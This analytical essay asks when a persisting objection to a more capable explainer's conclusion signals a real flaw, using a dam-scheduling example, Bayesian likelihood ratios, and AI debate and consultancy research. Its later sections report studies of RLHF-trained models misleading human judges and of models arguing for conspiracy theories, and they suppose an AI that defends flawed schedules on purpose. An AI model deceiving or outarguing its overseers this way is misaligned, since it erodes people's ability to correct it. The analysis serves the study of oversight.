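# Whether an objection that survives explanation reveals a flaw when the explainer is far more capable

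## The question, the parties and the possible reasons an objection persists

People often have to judge conclusions reached by a better reasoner. Patients judge the advice of surgeons, ministers judge the advice of economists, and ordinary users increasingly judge the output of AI systems that outperform them at the task. An explanation usually helps, but sometimes the weaker party still objects after the stronger party has answered. The weaker party may have seen an error, may have failed to follow the answer, or may object for some other reason. Debate theory, the philosophy of disagreement and experiments with non-expert judges all bear on how to tell these cases apart. The problem has become practical in AI safety, where people hope to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

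Suppose a dam stores water for a city and for farms, and also catches floods before they reach the towns downstream. Its operators follow a *rule curve*, a set of target water levels for each month of the year. An AI recommends a new release schedule that would keep the reservoir fuller through the autumn and empty part of it only when a storm is forecast. An engineer who has worked at the dam for twenty years objects that this leaves too little room for a flood. The AI answers with forty pages of inflow statistics, simulated storms and cost estimates. The engineer reads them all and still objects. The dam's director must choose a schedule before the rains start.

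The case is fictional but close to real practice. In Ningbo, in eastern China, a forecasting model updates its advice on reservoir releases every five minutes and dispatchers adjust the flow, according to Global Times' *Chinese cities turn to AI forecasts, smart radar networks* (2026). Gangrade, Lu and colleagues observe in *Machine Learning Assisted Reservoir Operation Model for Long-Term Water Management Simulation* that experienced operators use their own judgement alongside their targets, to allow for local constraints that the targets cannot capture precisely.

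The AI in this story is the *explainer*, the more capable reasoner that reaches a conclusion and gives reasons for it. A human expert can fill the same role. The engineer is the *objector*, the weaker reasoner who disputes the conclusion or a step towards it. The *capability gap* is how much better the explainer is at the kind of reasoning in dispute. It varies by task. The AI may be far better than the engineer at simulating ten thousand storm seasons but know somewhat less about how the gates behave in a frost. A *surviving objection* is one that the objector still holds after the explainer has answered it. This definition sets no standard for the answer, so it covers objections that survive forty careful pages as well as those that survive one evasive paragraph, though these are very different cases.

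### Three observers

The explainer, the objector and the person who has to decide may interpret the same surviving objection differently, because each can see something the others cannot.

The AI has its own calculations in full, but it doesn't know how the engineer sees them. The engineer may well send back the same two-line message whether they found a real error or stopped following the calculations on page nine.

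The engineer knows what she has seen at the dam, what she wants, and whether she means what she says. She is less reliable at judging whether she has understood the explanation. A step can look wrong because it is wrong or because she has misread it, and the two feel much alike to her.

The director has a document, an objection, and perhaps a record of how often each party has been right before. He doesn't have the calculations in his head or the twenty years on site. He needs to know how much more often an objection like this one survives explanation when the schedule is flawed than when it is sound. Statisticians call this comparison the likelihood ratio. In everyday use of AI, one person has both his role and the engineer's. They ask a chatbot a question, doubt the answer, still doubt it after reading the explanation, and then have to decide what to do.

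### More causes than two

Water management has a real disagreement roughly like this one. Researchers have spent decades developing programs that compute the best way to operate a reservoir, and managers have mostly not used them. Pianosi, Dobson and Wagener (2020), in *Use of Reservoir Operation Optimization Methods in Practice*, surveyed water companies in England and Wales. The ten that replied hold 88% of the supply storage there. Some researchers argue that people are reluctant to accept the results because they cannot understand how the algorithms work. Consultants whom the survey team interviewed gave a different explanation. One said that optimised results are "inherently optimistic" because they assume a system that works perfectly. The team also asked the companies directly, and no particular reason emerged. Other obstacles, such as the cost of training staff and the need for regulators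 to approve a method, were unrelated to either explanation.

So an objection can persist for at least eight reasons, not just because the reasoning is flawed or the objector failed to follow it.

| Why the objection persists | In the dam case | Is the schedule sound? |
|---|---|---|
| The conclusion is false | The simulations understate how fast the river rises, and the engineer has noticed | No |
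| The conclusion is true but the explanation is bad | Page 12 gives the wrong spillway capacity; the error changes nothing, but she keeps pointing at it | Yes |
| The objector lacks premises | She has never met the forecasting method on which the early releases depend | Either |
| The argument exceeds the objector's capacity | She can check any one page but cannot hold the forty together | Either |
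| The objector has facts that the explainer lacks | A gate sticks in cold weather, and no record shows it | No, if the gate matters |
| The parties have different interests or values | She accepts every number and still puts the towns ahead of the farms | Depends on whose aims count |
| The objector has a policy of not yielding to clever arguments | She decided years ago that no document would talk her out of keeping flood space | Either |
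| The objector argues in bad faith | She privately thinks the schedule is fine and wants the project to fail | Either |

Whether the schedule is sound and why the engineer keeps objecting to it are separate questions, but "real flaw or failure to follow" treats them as one. An engineer who can't follow the explanation at all may still be objecting to a schedule that will flood a town. An objection can also have several causes at once, and probably does in most long arguments.

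A weaker reasoner can sometimes recognize a false conclusion. Gangrade and colleagues trained a neural network on past data from two reservoirs that serve the Atlanta area to predict their daily releases. When they calculated the water levels that those releases implied, the levels were not physically feasible. Someone who knows nothing about neural networks could catch this error by keeping a running total of water in and water out.

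The explanation of a true conclusion may contain an error that doesn't affect the result, as on page 12, or it may have little to do with how the explainer reached that conclusion. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that a language model's account of its answer can be plausible without describing the process that produced the answer. An engineer could then correctly refute all forty pages without showing that the schedule is wrong.

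An objection may also persist because there is no explanation that a person can read. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with the company's AI. The proof was millions of lines of Lean, a programming language for checking proofs by computer. Landymore (2026) reported in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that two organisations behind Lean and its library confirmed the proof the next day, but that no paper in ordinary language came with it. A mathematician who complained of not seeing why the hypothesis holds would have had a fair point about the explanation, but this would not have made the hypothesis any less true.

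Missing premises and limited capacity can both look like a failure to understand, but teaching can fix only the first. A listener's *inferential distance* from an argument is the number of premises and concepts she must acquire before it can make sense, and she can shorten it with time. Sometimes she is missing only the meaning of a word. Most of the managers in the English and Welsh survey took "reservoir optimisation" to mean sharing water out among sources and users, whereas researchers usually mean spreading releases over time. To illustrate limited capacity, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, imagine a person who can follow only three statements at a time being given an argument of a hundred. She can check every step and still not understand the whole. They also allow that some sound arguments may depend on concepts the listener cannot grasp, or on methods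 that nobody can convince her to trust. Listeners can also simply make mistakes. Zhang and colleagues include human checking errors in their model, so every extra check on a true claim gives it another chance to fail.

Irving and colleagues worry about *belief bias*, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already believes. This case falls awkwardly between these two, because a person can have every premise and ample ability and still show the bias. It is perhaps best counted as a limit of capacity, though an intelligence test would not necessarily reveal it.

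The most respectable reason for an objection to persist is that the objector has facts the explainer lacks, and the reservoir survey gives reason to take this possibility seriously. Pianosi and colleagues note that research models typically leave out things like the recurrent faults of ageing equipment, which operators may know well and worry about. But they also caution that the summary figures managers base decisions on usually depend on a small number of inputs. Most additions to a model might therefore change the decision very little, so the engineer can be right about the gate but mistaken in thinking it affects the decision.

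When an objection rests on interests or values, further calculation may not resolve it. *A Proactive Approach for Short-Term Reservoir Operation*, by Wilson, Hughes and colleagues, describes how reservoir operators have to balance conserving water against preventing floods and keeping the dam safe, often within days or hours. Two people can agree on the odds of a flood but disagree about how much irrigation water to give up to lower them. The Riemann proof drew an objection partly of this kind. In the Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), mathematicians doubted that anyone could confirm the proof with full certainty. The Lean organisations' check answers that doubt, but no check of correctness can answer their larger complaint that such a proof puts technical validity above understanding and accountability.

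A policy of not yielding can be stubbornness, but it can also be a sensible precaution for someone who expects to lose arguments whether or not she is right. Irving and colleagues take seriously the possibility that a strong AI with bad aims could talk a person into something dangerous through text alone, and they suggest keeping its statements short. The engineer takes a cruder precaution by deciding beforehand which conclusions she will not accept on argument alone. Her objection therefore survives both good and bad answers. An objection made in bad faith does too, but an engineer following a policy would tell the director about it if he asked.

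### Debate and consultancy

AI safety researchers have designed two set-ups for a judge who is weaker than the speakers. In *debate*, which Irving and colleagues proposed as a way to train AI systems, two AIs each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A person reads the exchange and picks as the winner the AI that gave the most true and useful information. In their example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge does not need to have thought of passports, or to hear everything about either place, because each speaker has an incentive to attack the weakest point in the other's case. The hope that debate will work rests on the claim that telling a lie is harder than refuting one, which Irving and colleagues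 treat as something to test in each setting. The claim could fail, for instance, when an argument is so long that neither side can find its fatal error in reasonable time. Later work calls this an *obfuscated argument*.

They support the hope with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much time or memory a problem needs. In the analogy, a fast procedure *H* that outputs yes or no replaces the human judge. If a single speaker offers a statement *x* in support of an answer to a question *q*, the judge can settle questions of the form ∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*), meaning that there is some statement *H* will accept. These questions make up the class NP, the problems whose answers are easy to check once someone supplies them. If two speakers alternate and both play perfectly, the judge can settle questions of the form ∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …). This means that Alice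 has an opening such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further reply, and so on until *H* accepts. With enough turns, this covers PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve in a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Most theorists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP.

Counting primes shows how such a weak judge can settle the debate. Alice states how many primes lie below some enormous number, and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for one of the halves must be wrong, and Bob says which. They split that half again and keep going until they disagree about a single number. The judge does some addition and checks whether that number is prime. Irving and colleagues call all this an analogy, since people are not procedures and real AIs do not play perfectly.

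*Consultancy* is debate without the opponent. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced it as a baseline for debate in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Their judge chose between two answers to a question about a long story she had not read. A consultant who had read it defended one of the answers, chosen at random, so he argued for the wrong one half the time. The judge could question him for as long as she thought it worthwhile before deciding. The random assignment makes this a deliberately harsh test. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) prefers *open* consultancy as a comparison, where the consultant argues for the answer it favours, because having to defend an assigned answer can make consultancy look worse than it is.

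Zhang and colleagues observe that a person weighing one model's answer is in a consultancy. The director of the dam is also in a consultancy rather than a debate, even with the engineer present. Debate relies on speakers of about equal strength, and Irving and colleagues warn that a speaker who is too strong may be able to lie in ways the other cannot refute. The engineer is arguing against something much better at arguing than she is, so any reassurance the director takes from the theory of debate does not automatically apply when the engineer fails to win.

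A good deal of human control over AI depends on that unequal exchange. In *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Anthropic asks its AI model not to undermine human oversight during the current phase of AI development, and concedes that the model may not always live up to the document. Such oversight eventually requires a person to say no to a system that has an answer ready. If a long and good enough answer always overrides the refusal, people can correct the system only where they can out-argue it, which they will be able to do less often as the capability gap widens. Letting every refusal stand would preserve people's ability to correct the system, but they would lose the benefit of whatever it sees that its critics cannot, which at the dam might be a summer's water for the farms.

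## How much a surviving objection should change a belief

The dam's director has to turn "she still objects" into a degree of worry, and two frequencies do most of that work. The *hit rate* is the share of flawed conclusions against which an objection survives. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound conclusions against which one survives. The first divided by the second is the likelihood ratio, and the rule for using it is:

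odds of a flaw afterwards = odds of a flaw beforehand × hit rate ÷ false-alarm rate

The odds of a flaw are the probability that there is one divided by the probability that there is none, so a 1% chance means odds of 1 to 99.

To derive the rule, let *F* stand for "the schedule is flawed" and *S* for "the objection survives". By the definition of conditional probability, *P*(*F* | *S*) = *P*(*F*) *P*(*S* | *F*) / *P*(*S*), and the same holds with not-*F* in place of *F*. Dividing the first equation by the second cancels *P*(*S*) and leaves

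*P*(*F* | *S*) / *P*(not-*F* | *S*) = [*P*(*F*) / *P*(not-*F*)] × [*P*(*S* | *F*) / *P*(*S* | not-*F*)].

This is the odds form of Bayes' theorem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) describes the last factor as how much better a hypothesis predicts the evidence than its negation does. How strongly the engineer feels, or how well she writes, matters only if it is associated with a different hit rate or false-alarm rate.

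Suppose that 1% of the AI's 10,000 schedules are flawed, and that the engineer's objections survive explanation for 60 of those 100. How strongly a surviving objection suggests a flaw depends on how often her objections also survive for the 9,900 sound schedules.

| False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio | Flawed schedules she still opposes | Sound schedules she still opposes | Chance that a schedule she opposes is flawed |
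|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 60 | 5,940 | 1.0% |
| 25% | 2.4 | 60 | 2,475 | 2.4% |
| 4% | 15 | 60 | 396 | 13.2% |

She catches the same 60 flawed schedules in every row, so a director can't tell which row applies to him just by remembering that she was right about the spillway. He also needs to know how often she held out against schedules that turned out fine, and people tend to keep worse records of that.

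The rule also shows how people can agree about an objection and still disagree about the schedule. If the engineer thinks one AI schedule in five is flawed, a ratio of 2.4 raises her probability that this one is flawed from 20% to 37.5%. The same ratio raises the director's from 1% to 2.4%. They would do better to argue about how often these schedules are flawed than about her objection.

### Two ways a large gap can make the objection worthless

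One way for the ratio of hit rate to false-alarm rate to be 1 is for the listener to follow none of the explanation. If forty sound pages and forty flawed pages look the same to the engineer, she will object to both equally often. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) proves a general version of this: whatever a judge computes from what it perceives is the same for any two cases it cannot tell apart. The engineer's ratio is therefore 1 whether she always objects or decides by tossing a coin.

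*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five language models could check restaurant recommendations against a customer's requirements. Half the recommendations broke one requirement, and the models were always shown a review that exposed the error. When one model was given a long account of how each recommendation came about, and reviews that did not name the restaurant they described, it rejected nearly all the wrong recommendations but also 96% of the correct ones. Its rejections were almost no evidence of an error. Adding the restaurant's name to each review cut its false alarms to 65%, so it rejected wrong recommendations about 1.5 times as often as correct ones. Part of the trouble was that the model could not connect the reviews to the restaurant it was judging.

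The other way is for the explainer to persuade the listener whether or not she is right. Then no objection survives, both rates are zero, and the director has only the engineer's agreement to weigh, which is also worthless because she would have agreed to a bad schedule just as readily. If an objection survives because she was tired and stopped reading, it is about as likely to concern a sound schedule as a flawed one, so its ratio is about 1.

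In Slate Star Codex's *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the blogger describes reading a book of pseudohistory and finding it obviously correct, then finding the rebuttals obviously correct, then the rebuttals of the rebuttals. He escaped this cycle by reading several rival cranks. Each seemed to have proved his theory, but the theories contradicted one another, so most of them had to be wrong. If false arguments convince a reader as easily as true ones do, being convinced is no evidence that an argument is true, and the reader should keep her original belief.

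Training can make an AI somewhat better at persuading people to accept wrong answers, without anyone intending it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to earn human approval, then gave people a few minutes to judge each answer. On questions about a long passage, one round of training raised the share of wrong answers that people accepted from 41.0% to 65.1%, while the answers were hardly more often correct. People still rejected about a third of the wrong answers.

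A wide capability gap does not guarantee either outcome. Mahran points out that two observers often each distinguish cases that the other treats as the same, and expects this to be normal. For any flaw that involves the sticking gate, the engineer's ratio may be well above 1, however far behind she is on everything else.

### Seeing the difference and being ready to object

A hit rate of 60% could belong to a perceptive engineer or to one who objects to most things. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, separates these two traits. Suppose each schedule gives the engineer some impression of wrongness, measured as a number. Sound schedules produce numbers scattered in a bell curve around 0, with a standard deviation of 1. Flawed ones produce the same curve shifted up by an amount *d*′, her *discriminability*. She objects whenever the number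 exceeds a threshold, her *criterion*. Researchers recover *d*′ from the two rates by the formula

*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate),

where *z* turns a proportion into the matching position on the bell curve. Nothing in the formula depends on where she sets the threshold, so *d*′ stays put if she merely becomes more suspicious.

| Discriminability | Criterion | False-alarm rate | Hit rate | Ratio if she objects | Ratio if she agrees |
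|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 20% | 56% | 2.8 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 1.64 | 5% | 26% | 5.2 | 0.78 |
| 0.2 | 0.84 | 20% | 26% | 1.3 | 0.92 |
| 0.2 | 1.64 | 5% | 7% | 1.5 | 0.97 |

The last column applies the same rule to her agreement, dividing the share of flawed schedules she accepts by the share of sound ones she accepts. A ratio below 1 lowers the odds of a flaw. Doctors do the same with negative test results. The overview *Diagnostic tests performance indices* includes a worked case with a ratio of 10.3 for a positive result and 0.3 for a negative one.

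An engineer with a discriminability of 1 can make her objections nearly twice as informative by objecting less readily, but she then misses more flaws and her agreement becomes less reassuring. With a discriminability of 0.2, she gains almost nothing from objecting less readily. At the same hit rate of 26%, an objection multiplies the odds of a flaw by 5.2 when her discriminability is 1 and by 1.3 when it is 0.2. If the capability gap lowers her discriminability, as one would expect on the steps where she is weakest, asking her to object less readily will not restore it.

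Explanations can also move the criterion, and in two experiments with AI judges they moved it in opposite directions. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, showed 14 models a picture, a question and a proposed answer, with or without an explanation. A plain explanation reduced the average rejection rate from 42.4% to 29.7% for wrong answers and from 23.3% to 12.6% for right answers. Average discriminability did not clearly change. The judges became more accepting and caught fewer errors, but each remaining rejection was stronger evidence of an error, because the ratio of the two rates rose from 1.8 to 2.4. On a separate set of questions about objects in pictures, the ratio rose from about 5 to about 14. These ratios roughly span the range between the middle and bottom rows of the dam's first table.

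In the restaurant experiment, longer accounts made the checkers more suspicious. Where the reviews did not name their restaurants, the five models together already caught 99% of the errors, so the extra rejections were of correct work. False alarms rose from 39% to 60%, and the ratio of the catch rate to the false alarm rate fell from 2.5 to 1.7. Discriminability again barely changed. Chen and colleagues had told their checkers that the assistant is sometimes wrong and to verify its claims, which may explain some of the contrast. When Cai and colleagues told their judges to accept answers conservatively, the judges also rejected more of the wrong answers on average.

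A director who learns that the AI's explanations have halved the engineer's objections doesn't yet know whether she understands more or has just become less critical. To find out, he would need her verdicts on some schedules whose quality he already knows.

### Objections that outlast many explanations

People often feel that an objection must have something in it if ten explanations have failed to shift it. A simple model shows when this is right. Call an objection *sound* if the schedule really is flawed and *baseless* if it is not, ignoring for now whether the engineer has put her finger on the right flaw. Suppose each round of explanation removes a sound objection with probability *a* and a baseless one with probability *b*. After *k* rounds a share (1 − *a*)^*k* of the sound objections remains, and a share (1 − *b*)^*k* of the baseless ones. The likelihood ratio of a survivor is therefore

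starting ratio × ((1 − *a*) / (1 − *b*))^*k*.

With *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.3, each round multiplies the ratio by 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14, and ten rounds multiply it by about 3.8. An objection that began at 2.8 ends at 10.7, which would raise a 1% chance of a flaw to nearly 10%. But only 11% of the sound objections survive all ten rounds. The engineer's hit rate falls from 56% to 6%, so a director who waits for objections to survive that long will hear about very few of the flawed schedules.

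If *a* = *b*, the factor is 1 however many rounds there are. The surviving objections are as informative as they were at the start, because explanation removes objections at random. Agreement becomes less informative with each round, because more of it comes from people who were right and gave way.

When *a* is greater than *b*, each round an objection survives counts against it. If we swap the numbers, so that *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.2, the ratio of 2.8 drops below 1 after eight rounds. From then on, the schedules she still opposes are slightly safer than average. This could happen if sound objections tend to rest on reasons, which a clever explainer can attack, while baseless ones rest on a dislike of the project that arguments don't change. It could also happen if the explainer works harder to defend its bad schedules than its good ones.

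Which case holds seems to depend a good deal on whether the explainer is honest. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had an AI argue for or against it. Nearly all the theories were false, so arguing against one resembles removing a baseless objection, while arguing for one resembles wearing down a sound doubt. A model with its safeguards removed and permission to lie lowered belief by 12.1 points out of 100 when arguing against the theory and raised it by 13.6 when arguing for it. The difference was not statistically significant, which looks like *a* = *b*. When the researchers told a standard version of the model to use only accurate arguments, it lowered belief by 11.0 points but raised it by only 4.6.

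This is encouraging, with some reservations. Part of the gap arose because the model told to be accurate often ended up arguing against the theory it was supposed to promote. When it did promote the theory, it still had some success by choosing true facts and leaving out their context, so checking each sentence of an explanation would not reveal the problem. The averages also hide that, even with the lying model, 16% of people moved 40 points or more away from a theory, and only 7% moved that far towards one. If giving up an objection takes a large change of mind, *b* may exceed *a* even with the lying model. The participants also described themselves as uncertain and had only a single conversation, so their situation was quite different from that of an engineer on her tenth reply.

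*Just the Facts* (2026) gives a reason to expect honest explanation to remove baseless beliefs. Its experiments also used AI conversations to reduce belief in conspiracies. They varied the conversations in many ways, such as halving the length of the replies or announcing that the AI meant to persuade. The effect weakened substantially only when the AI was told to persuade without facts and arguments. This is evidence about *b*, but it doesn't show how well the same flow of facts would dislodge a true belief.

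The model's weakest assumption is probably that *a* and *b* stay the same from round to round. Some objectors will never yield, because they have a policy against yielding or are acting in bad faith. Suppose they make up a tenth of each group, and the rest behave as in the first example. The factor then rises to about 1.7 after seven rounds and falls back towards 1, because the people still objecting are increasingly those no explanation could have moved. A twentieth round therefore makes a surviving objection less informative. An engineer who gives up from exhaustion also distorts the count, because her objection is recorded as removed even though nobody answered it.

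### The chance of a flaw before anyone objects

The rule needs a starting probability, usually called the *prior*. It should reflect everything the director knew before the objection, such as how similar schedules have performed. If he has already become less confident in the schedule because the engineer dislikes it, applying the ratio afterwards counts her opinion twice.

We should start with a lower probability that a more capable explainer is wrong, because it makes fewer mistakes when it is trying to get the answer right. This matters a lot in the dam case. If the AI's honest schedules fail one time in two hundred, most objections to them will be mistaken, even when the objector is good.

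But capability does not guarantee that the explainer is trying to get the answer right. Most of the language models that Costello and colleagues tested argued for falsehoods on request. GPT-5.2 mostly refused and argued against the conspiracy theory instead, but three other leading models of the time complied in at least 88% of conversations. Wen and colleagues trained models with rewards for looking right, and some of these models defended wrong answers with selected or invented evidence, though they had not been instructed to deceive anyone.

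Suppose the director thinks there is a 2% chance that the AI's aims conflict with his own. He expects half its schedules to be flawed if they do, and 0.5% if they don't. His prior probability that a schedule is flawed is then 0.98 × 0.5% + 0.02 × 50%, or about 1.5%, and two thirds of that comes from the AI's possible aims. If the AI were ten times more accurate in its honest work, the prior would fall only to about 1.05%. Beyond a certain level of skill, further evidence of the AI's ability hardly reassures him, and evidence about its aims matters much more.

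The ratio also depends on the explainer's aims. An explainer that wants a flawed schedule to pass will presumably defend it well, so the engineer's objections will survive less often against those schedules. If she holds out against 56% of honest errors but only 5% of deliberately defended ones, her overall hit rate under the 1.5% prior is about 22%. With false alarms at 20%, her ratio falls from 2.8 to 1.1. The director then has more reason to worry about the schedule, but the engineer's objection or silence is weaker evidence of whether it is flawed.

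### Unlikely flaws and uninformative objections

Even after a good objection, a flaw will often still be improbable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Bayes' Theorem* gives the example of a drug test on a man from a population in which 3% use heroin. The test detects 95% of users and wrongly flags 10% of non-users. A positive result raises the probability that he is a user more than sevenfold, to 22.7%, but he probably still isn't one. The supplement distinguishes *incremental* evidence, which is how much a result shifts a belief, from *total* evidence, which is where the belief ends up. The familiar mistake is to conclude from a large shift that the man uses heroin. With a trusted AI, it is at least as tempting to make the opposite mistake and dismiss an objection to its schedule as worthless because the schedule is still probably fine.

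In the dam example, the schedule has an 87% chance of being sound after an objection with a ratio of 15, and a 99% chance after one with a ratio of 1. Someone who asks only whether the AI is probably right would answer yes in both cases and miss that the first objection raises the chance of a flaw from 1% to 13%. Whether 13% is enough to hold the schedule back depends on how much harm a flood and a dry summer would each do.

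If a second engineer also objects with a ratio of 15, and she reached her view independently, the chance of a flaw rises from 13% to 69%. A hundred objections with a ratio of 1 would leave the chance at its starting value of 1%. Independence is a demanding condition, though. Two engineers who trained in the same office and had trouble with the same page may well be making the same mistake, in which case the second objection adds very little.

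## Finding out what the objection rests on and whether the objector followed

The engineer's likelihood ratio averages over very different objections, some about gates in a frost and some about storm statistics. A director who finds out which kind he has can judge it more accurately than the average ratio would let him. He should establish what the engineer is attacking, then whether missing background explains her trouble, then whether she can use the argument she rejects, and finally which single point would change somebody's mind.

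### What the objection attacks

A *located objection* names the step or premise that the objector says is wrong. The director can often get one by asking the engineer to mark it on the page. The step or premise she marks will usually fit one of these rows.

| What she attacks | In the dam case | Effect of a wide capability gap |
|---|---|---|
| An inference | "A dry October doesn't make a November flood less likely, as page 20 assumes" | Weakens the objection, since the AI is better at this kind of step |
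| A public premise | "The spillway can't pass that much water" | Matters little once someone looks up the figure |
| A fact only she has | "Gate three sticks in a frost" | None until the AI has the fact |
| Her own interests or values | "I live below the dam, and irrigation isn't worth that risk to me" | None on what she wants, some on how to get it |

People don't always know which row their objection belongs in, or want to admit it. It helps to ask whether she would still object if every number in the document were right. If so, she is probably defending an interest, a value or a policy of not yielding. It also helps to ask whether someone who had never visited the dam could have raised the same point. If not, she may know a fact that the AI doesn't.

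Better reasoning gets more out of the information an explainer has, but it doesn't supply a fact that nobody recorded. Interests are a little different. The AI may know better than the engineer which schedule would protect her house, and it might predict her preferences quite well, but that doesn't replace her say in what happens to the house.

A dispute between sheep farmers and government scientists shows how much the target matters. In May 1986 thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England. Officials first said the effects would be negligible, but on 20 June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep there. Scientists expected the ban to last about three weeks. The last restrictions in Britain ended in June 2012, according to *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK* (Nisbet, 2026).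 In *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), Brian Wynne used long interviews with the Cumbrian farmers to work out why they had stopped believing the scientists.

The scientists knew how quickly a lamb gets rid of caesium and how caesium behaves in lowland clay, which binds it so that plants cannot take it up. But the hills have acid, peaty soil, where caesium stays mobile, so it kept passing from the soil into the grass and then into the lambs. The farmers didn't catch this error. Some ecologists told Wynne that they had known about it and had warned the government at the time.

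The scientists wanted to test whether spreading a mineral called bentonite would bind the caesium, so they fenced sheep into plots on the hillside. The farmers, who knew about sheep, pointed out that these animals were used to roaming open hills and would lose condition behind fences, which would ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored them, and later quietly abandoned the work for that very reason. Officials also advised farmers to keep their lambs longer on the cleaner grass in the valleys, but hill farms have very little of it, and one farmer correctly said it would "be reduced to a desert in days".

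The farmers were partly right about where the caesium came from. Many suspected Sellafield, the nuclear complex nearby, where a reactor had burned in 1957. The scientists replied that the ratio between two forms of caesium matched Chernobyl's fallout. One form decays much faster than the other, so the ratio shows how old the material is. It was about two to one in Chernobyl's fallout and ten to one in Sellafield's. The scientists later admitted that only about half the caesium was from Chernobyl, and that the rest came from sources including weapons tests and the 1957 fire. But the farmers had no special knowledge of the source. They argued from a map on which the contamination curved around Sellafield, and from thirty years of official secrecy. The secrecy was a good reason to distrust the officials, but it was weaker evidence about where the caesium came from.

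Wynne's study shows that farmers who could not have corrected the soil chemistry could still correct the experiment. The farmers seem to have recognized this limit themselves, since Wynne found them reserved about the science but outspoken about the scientists' ignorance of hill farming. He did not count how often the farmers were wrong, so nobody can calculate a hit rate or a false-alarm rate from his study.

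The farmers' interests conflicted. Nisbet notes that a hill farm earns its only significant yearly income from spring lambs. Advice to wait therefore cost the farmers far more than it cost the people giving it. But many farmers had relatives and neighbours who worked at Sellafield, and the farmers rarely voiced their suspicions of the plant in public. An official who counted public objections would have concluded that hardly anyone doubted the scientists' account.

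If an objection rests on a fact that only the objector knows, the explainer's greater capability is no reason to doubt it until the objector shares that fact. Once the engineer reports that gate three is stuck shut, the AI can rerun its storm simulations with the gate closed. If the flood risk barely changes, any remaining dispute is about an inference, and the AI's greater capability counts against the engineer. The director should therefore check that the AI has redone the work using the engineer's fact. The Cumbrian farmers stated their fact about fences plainly, and their objection survived because nobody used it.

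### Missing background

When the engineer attacks an inference, she may have found a flaw in the argument, or she may lack the knowledge needed to follow it. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Expecting Short Inferential Distances*, describes why both sides easily confuse the two. Explainers tend to go back one step from their conclusion when their listener needs them to go back two or more. Listeners expect to see the support for any good argument in one step, so when an explainer relies on something they have never heard of, the claim seems unsupported.

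His example is a biologist who tells someone that evolution is the simplest explanation. The biologist has absorbed a long history of simple theories beating complicated ones, so he considers the remark close to decisive. The listener, who lacks that history, finds the remark mildly interesting, wonders why the biologist treats it as a knockdown argument, and concludes that he is infatuated with his own ideas. The biologist believes he has explained himself and concludes that there is no use talking to non-scientists.

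Yudkowsky traces explainers' habit of overestimating what others know to life in small bands without writing, where everyone shared the same background and nobody had to explain more than one new idea at a time. He gives no data for this origin, but the habit doesn't depend on it. An AI that has never met the engineer could make the same mistake as easily as a biologist could.

At the dam, the AI might write that its forecasts are reliable five days ahead, so the operators can wait for a storm warning before making room in the reservoir. The engineer objects that the schedule just assumes the forecast will be right. The AI may have years of comparisons between forecasts and actual storms, and may have allowed a margin for the storms that the forecasts missed. But if she has never seen the comparisons or the margin, this step looks as unsupported to her as it would if the AI had neither.

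The AI can separate the two cases by going back from the disputed step to something the engineer already accepts, then working forward one premise at a time. If she objected because the step was too far from what she knew, her objection should shift to earlier steps as the explanation goes back, then disappear once it reaches something familiar. If she still objects to the same step after accepting everything behind it, a flaw becomes more likely. This takes patience, and a smooth explainer could slip in a false premise, so the director would do well to have someone else check any premise that is new to her.

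### Whether teaching can always close the distance

People disagree about whether enough teaching could close any inferential distance, or whether there is a limit to what a person can grasp. David Deutsch, a physicist and a founder of quantum computing, holds that people are *universal explainers*, meaning that a person can come to understand anything that can be explained. In *David Deutsch*, an interview by Patel, he argues that a brain can run any program a computer can, apart from limits of speed and memory, and that people can extend both with machines.

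The astrophysicist Martin Rees suspects the opposite. He thinks parts of reality may be beyond our understanding, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. An online discussion, *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*, quotes Deutsch's reply from his book *The Beginning of Infinity*. Deutsch argues that if Rees means our brains are too slow or too small, computers can help us, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If Rees means a limit that no such help could remedy, he is claiming that the world is not explicable, which Deutsch compares to believing in the supernatural.

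The comparison with the supernatural seems too quick. A theory could make sense to some minds and not to others without anything supernatural being involved, and chimpanzees appear unable to understand theories that humans can. Deutsch believes that humans acquired the general ability to explain in a single jump. On that view, chimpanzees lack the ability and there is no higher level above ours, but he presents the lack of a higher level as a tentative assumption.

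People in the online discussion also doubted that computing something amounts to understanding it. One wrote that, with an endless notebook and endless time, he could work out a huge value of a mathematical function and still have nothing to say about the result. Another wrote that a kindergarten child could learn to manipulate the symbols of logic without knowing why. If they are right, extra memory lets the engineer check more of the AI's argument without necessarily grasping more of it. Someone who sided with Deutsch replied that people can create memory as they need it, so brain size sets no fixed limit.

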